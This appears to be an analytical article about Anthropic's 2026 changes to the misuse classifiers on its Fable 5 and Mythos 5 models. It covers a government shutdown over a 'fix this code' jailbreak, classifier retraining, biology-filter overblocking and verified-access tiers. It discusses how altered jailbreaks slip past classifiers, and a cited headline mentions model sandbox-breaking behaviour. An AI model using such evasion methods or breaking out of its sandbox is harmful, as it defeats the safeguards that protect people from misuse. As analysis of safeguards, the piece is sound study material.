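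These tests are good evidence that what Amazon found did little harm, but they don't show what else the technique could have done. Amazon used known and planted flaws, which many models can find, while the reason to restrict Fable 5 was its ability to find flaws that other models miss. To measure that danger, someone would have to try "fix this code" on software with flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. If the technique also worked on that software, the government's concern was reasonable even though Amazon's examples were trivial.

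Moussouris didn't think there was a flaw to fix. She told Axios that defenders can't scale up their work against attackers without this kind of help from AI models. Other security experts urged the government to lift the ban.

The demand to fix the jailbreak may also be impossible to meet. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and this case was harder than most because the request was to fix code, which programmers routinely ask AI models to do.

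Still, Anthropic already had a classifier and a weaker fallback model, Opus 4.8, so on Friday it could probably have rerouted most requests to repair insecure code within hours. That would have annoyed many programmers, but much less than losing the model for 19 days. It is unclear whether the government would have accepted this stopgap, since the 90-minute demand was to take the models down.

Sacks's and Anthropic's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic seems to have declined to withdraw the model because it thought the jailbreak trivial, and Sacks described this as refusing to fix the jailbreak. The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time to test whether other models could do what the jailbroken model did. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown removed hardly any of the reported danger. It did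 protect against a worse jailbreak that someone might have found in the meantime.

### July 1: the return with a stricter classifier

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic said the classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic's "over 99%" figure covers only the attack it already knew about. The company did not report the number of attempts or a figure for altered versions of the technique. In the rapid response experiments by Peng and colleagues, the best classifier was about 16 times more likely to miss an altered attack than the version it had learned from. If the same ratio applied here, a failure rate just under 1% would rise to up to 16%, though Fable 5's classifier could well do better or worse.

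CAISI tested the safeguards before Fable 5's return, so this update had an outside check. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic said the researchers held this view of both the old and the new safeguards, so their assessment doesn't show how much the update improved them.

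The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced the return but didn't say how many more. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's tests. For code with flaws that easy to find, the update gave honest programmers worse answers and took little away from attackers. It would have been more useful against someone using the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

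The dispute also led to the jailbreak severity scale and the HackerOne program for Fable 5.

### August 7: correcting the biology filter

Anthropic next dealt with the biology filter. It described the correction in five steps:

1. **Rewriting the rules.** Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution over several weeks and described harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology.
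2. **Consulting experts.** People inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. **Making new training data.** Staff developed examples that matched the new rules.
4. **Retraining.** They trained the classifier on those examples.
5. **Verification.** They checked that it allowed more harmless questions and still generally blocked harmful ones and professional research that could serve either purpose.

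In 2025 Anthropic could create and evaluate a classifier in less than three hours, so the first two steps and more extensive testing presumably took most of the time. The rules are hard to write because good and bad research can look identical. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood pressure drug captopril started by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

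Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which gives a rough idea of how wide the margin had been. If the update did little except let harmless requests through, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were for questions Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can safely answer.

The remaining blocks affected scientists more than readers might expect from the percentage. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their work. By then the weaker model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a false positive at least did less harm to the user.

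Outsiders could easily check the correction by rerunning the pseudonymous tester's questions. Fable 5 had blocked 32 of the 45 questions on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. If blocks on these questions fell by 85%, the model would now block about five.

### September and November: looser cybersecurity rules

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and loosened the cybersecurity filter. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

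Part of the drop came from a change in the rules, which now let users ask Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The model still wasn't allowed to write exploits, test whether someone could break into a network, or search compiled programs for flaws. In June, less than three months earlier, the government had shut down Fable 5 over a technique that made it identify vulnerabilities.

Anthropic may still have been right in July. Its stated policy was to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and there are fewer such flaws as other models improve. But for two months the company had blocked some harmless programming partly to prevent help that it then decided to offer.

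Anthropic tested the looser filter internally, hired two outside organizations to attack it, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. Nobody found a jailbreak of critical severity, though that doesn't rule out less serious ones.

The changes also addressed a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

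Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in these two subjects concerned cybersecurity.

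Chaining the company's percentages gives a rough picture of the whole correction:

| Version | Cybersecurity blocks (July = 100) | Biology blocks (launch = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 in July | 100 | 100 |
| Fable 5 after August 7 | 100 | 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | 40 | 15 |
| Fable 5.2 | 16 | 9 |

The true figures may differ, because Anthropic measured the changes in different products and described them inconsistently. In September it called the 60% a drop in false positives in one place and a drop in all interventions in another. It applied the 85% to all biology fallbacks in August, but only to those for harmless elementary and medical questions in September. The cybersecurity figures also use July's stricter classifier as their baseline, so part of the improvement only reversed the emergency update.

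Anthropic's own benchmark results also indicate how much the safeguards reduced performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. Fable 5 scored 42.0% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%, although Opus 5 was supposed to be less capable in the areas the safeguards cover. Anthropic said that interventions probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores. Some of the blocked tasks may have been ones Anthropic meant to block, so the gap doesn't measure only mistaken blocks.

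### Access for verified users

Even a better classifier can't always distinguish a professional's request from a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledged in July that whether to help someone break into a company's network depends on who is asking and whether the company has agreed. It expected to keep blocking such requests from the public until it had a better way to limit this help to people it could trust.

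Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks. On October 6, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, lists the conditions. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers simulated attacks and is open only to organizations. The third tier is Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security.

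Everyone in the program has to let Anthropic retain their data. By December 15, members with Defense Access must also stop using API keys (passwords for software) and switch to a login method that resists phishing. These conditions make sense because someone who stole a member's key would otherwise get the looser filters too.

A similar program for the life sciences gives researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional work. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 then, so a vaccine researcher outside those organizations still had to use the weaker model.

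Verification would help someone like Lee, but not a programmer whose ordinary debugging triggers the filter, who isn't doing security work and has little reason to apply. In October Anthropic said it was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding, a problem the July update had made worse.

### Which steps were hurried

Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter in at most 18 days, from the order on June 12 to the announcement on June 30, and spent some of that time in talks with the government. Anthropic took another 62 days to loosen it. The original biology filter lasted 59 days, although Fable 5 was offline for 19 of them.

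Some of the gap exists because the jobs were different. In June, staff had to stop one known technique, while in August they had to redraw the boundary between allowed and blocked requests for a whole science. Loosening a filter more slowly is also sensible, because attackers who get through don't report it, whereas users complain about false positives right away.

Anthropic was also under less pressure to fix false positives than it had been to bring Fable 5 back online. It lost business every day the model was offline, but once the model was back, programmers who got false positives could only complain or switch to another company. A lab could make up for this weaker pressure by setting a review date for every emergency rule on the day the rule takes effect.

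| Step | Checks that people have described | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch filters, June 9 | Thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks | Reviewed for attacks; false positives accepted for later |
| Government order, June 12 | Amazon's report and talks with Anthropic; no published technical review | Hurried |
| Stricter cyber classifier, July 1 | Tests by Anthropic and CAISI | Fast, but reviewed for attacks; more false positives accepted |
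| Biology correction, August 7 | Experts consulted; tests on harmful and harmless questions | Reviewed |
| Looser cyber filter, September 1 | Internal tests, two outside organizations and Gray Swan | Reviewed |
| Fable 5.2, November | Early tests of how much it blocks; Anthropic says it is as robust as before | Probably reviewed, but with less public evidence |

The emergency classifier was less rushed than the order that made it necessary. Anthropic had over two weeks, a known attack to test against and a government agency checking the result. Anthropic apparently noticed the extra false positives but either lacked the time to remove them or decided that returning the model mattered more.

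The evidence for the later corrections is weakest on missed attacks. In its August and September announcements, Anthropic said how much less the filters would block, but not what share of harmful requests they caught before and after the corrections. A lab can cut blocks by 85% by switching off most of the filter. The tests described make that very unlikely here, but outsiders need both numbers to judge whether a classifier became more accurate or only more permissive.

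### November 30: waiting for better filters

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause is separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Since the pause applies to general release, vetted users could presumably still get a new model first, as the Glasswing organizations did in April.

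In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice, releasing Fable 5 quickly with filters it knew were too broad. Avoiding false positives isn't a strong reason to wait, because holding the model back until August 7 wouldn't have helped people with everyday biology questions any sooner, and everyone else would have gone without it for those weeks. The case for the pause therefore depends on whether the filters, even with a wide margin, would miss too many dangerous requests to a stronger model.
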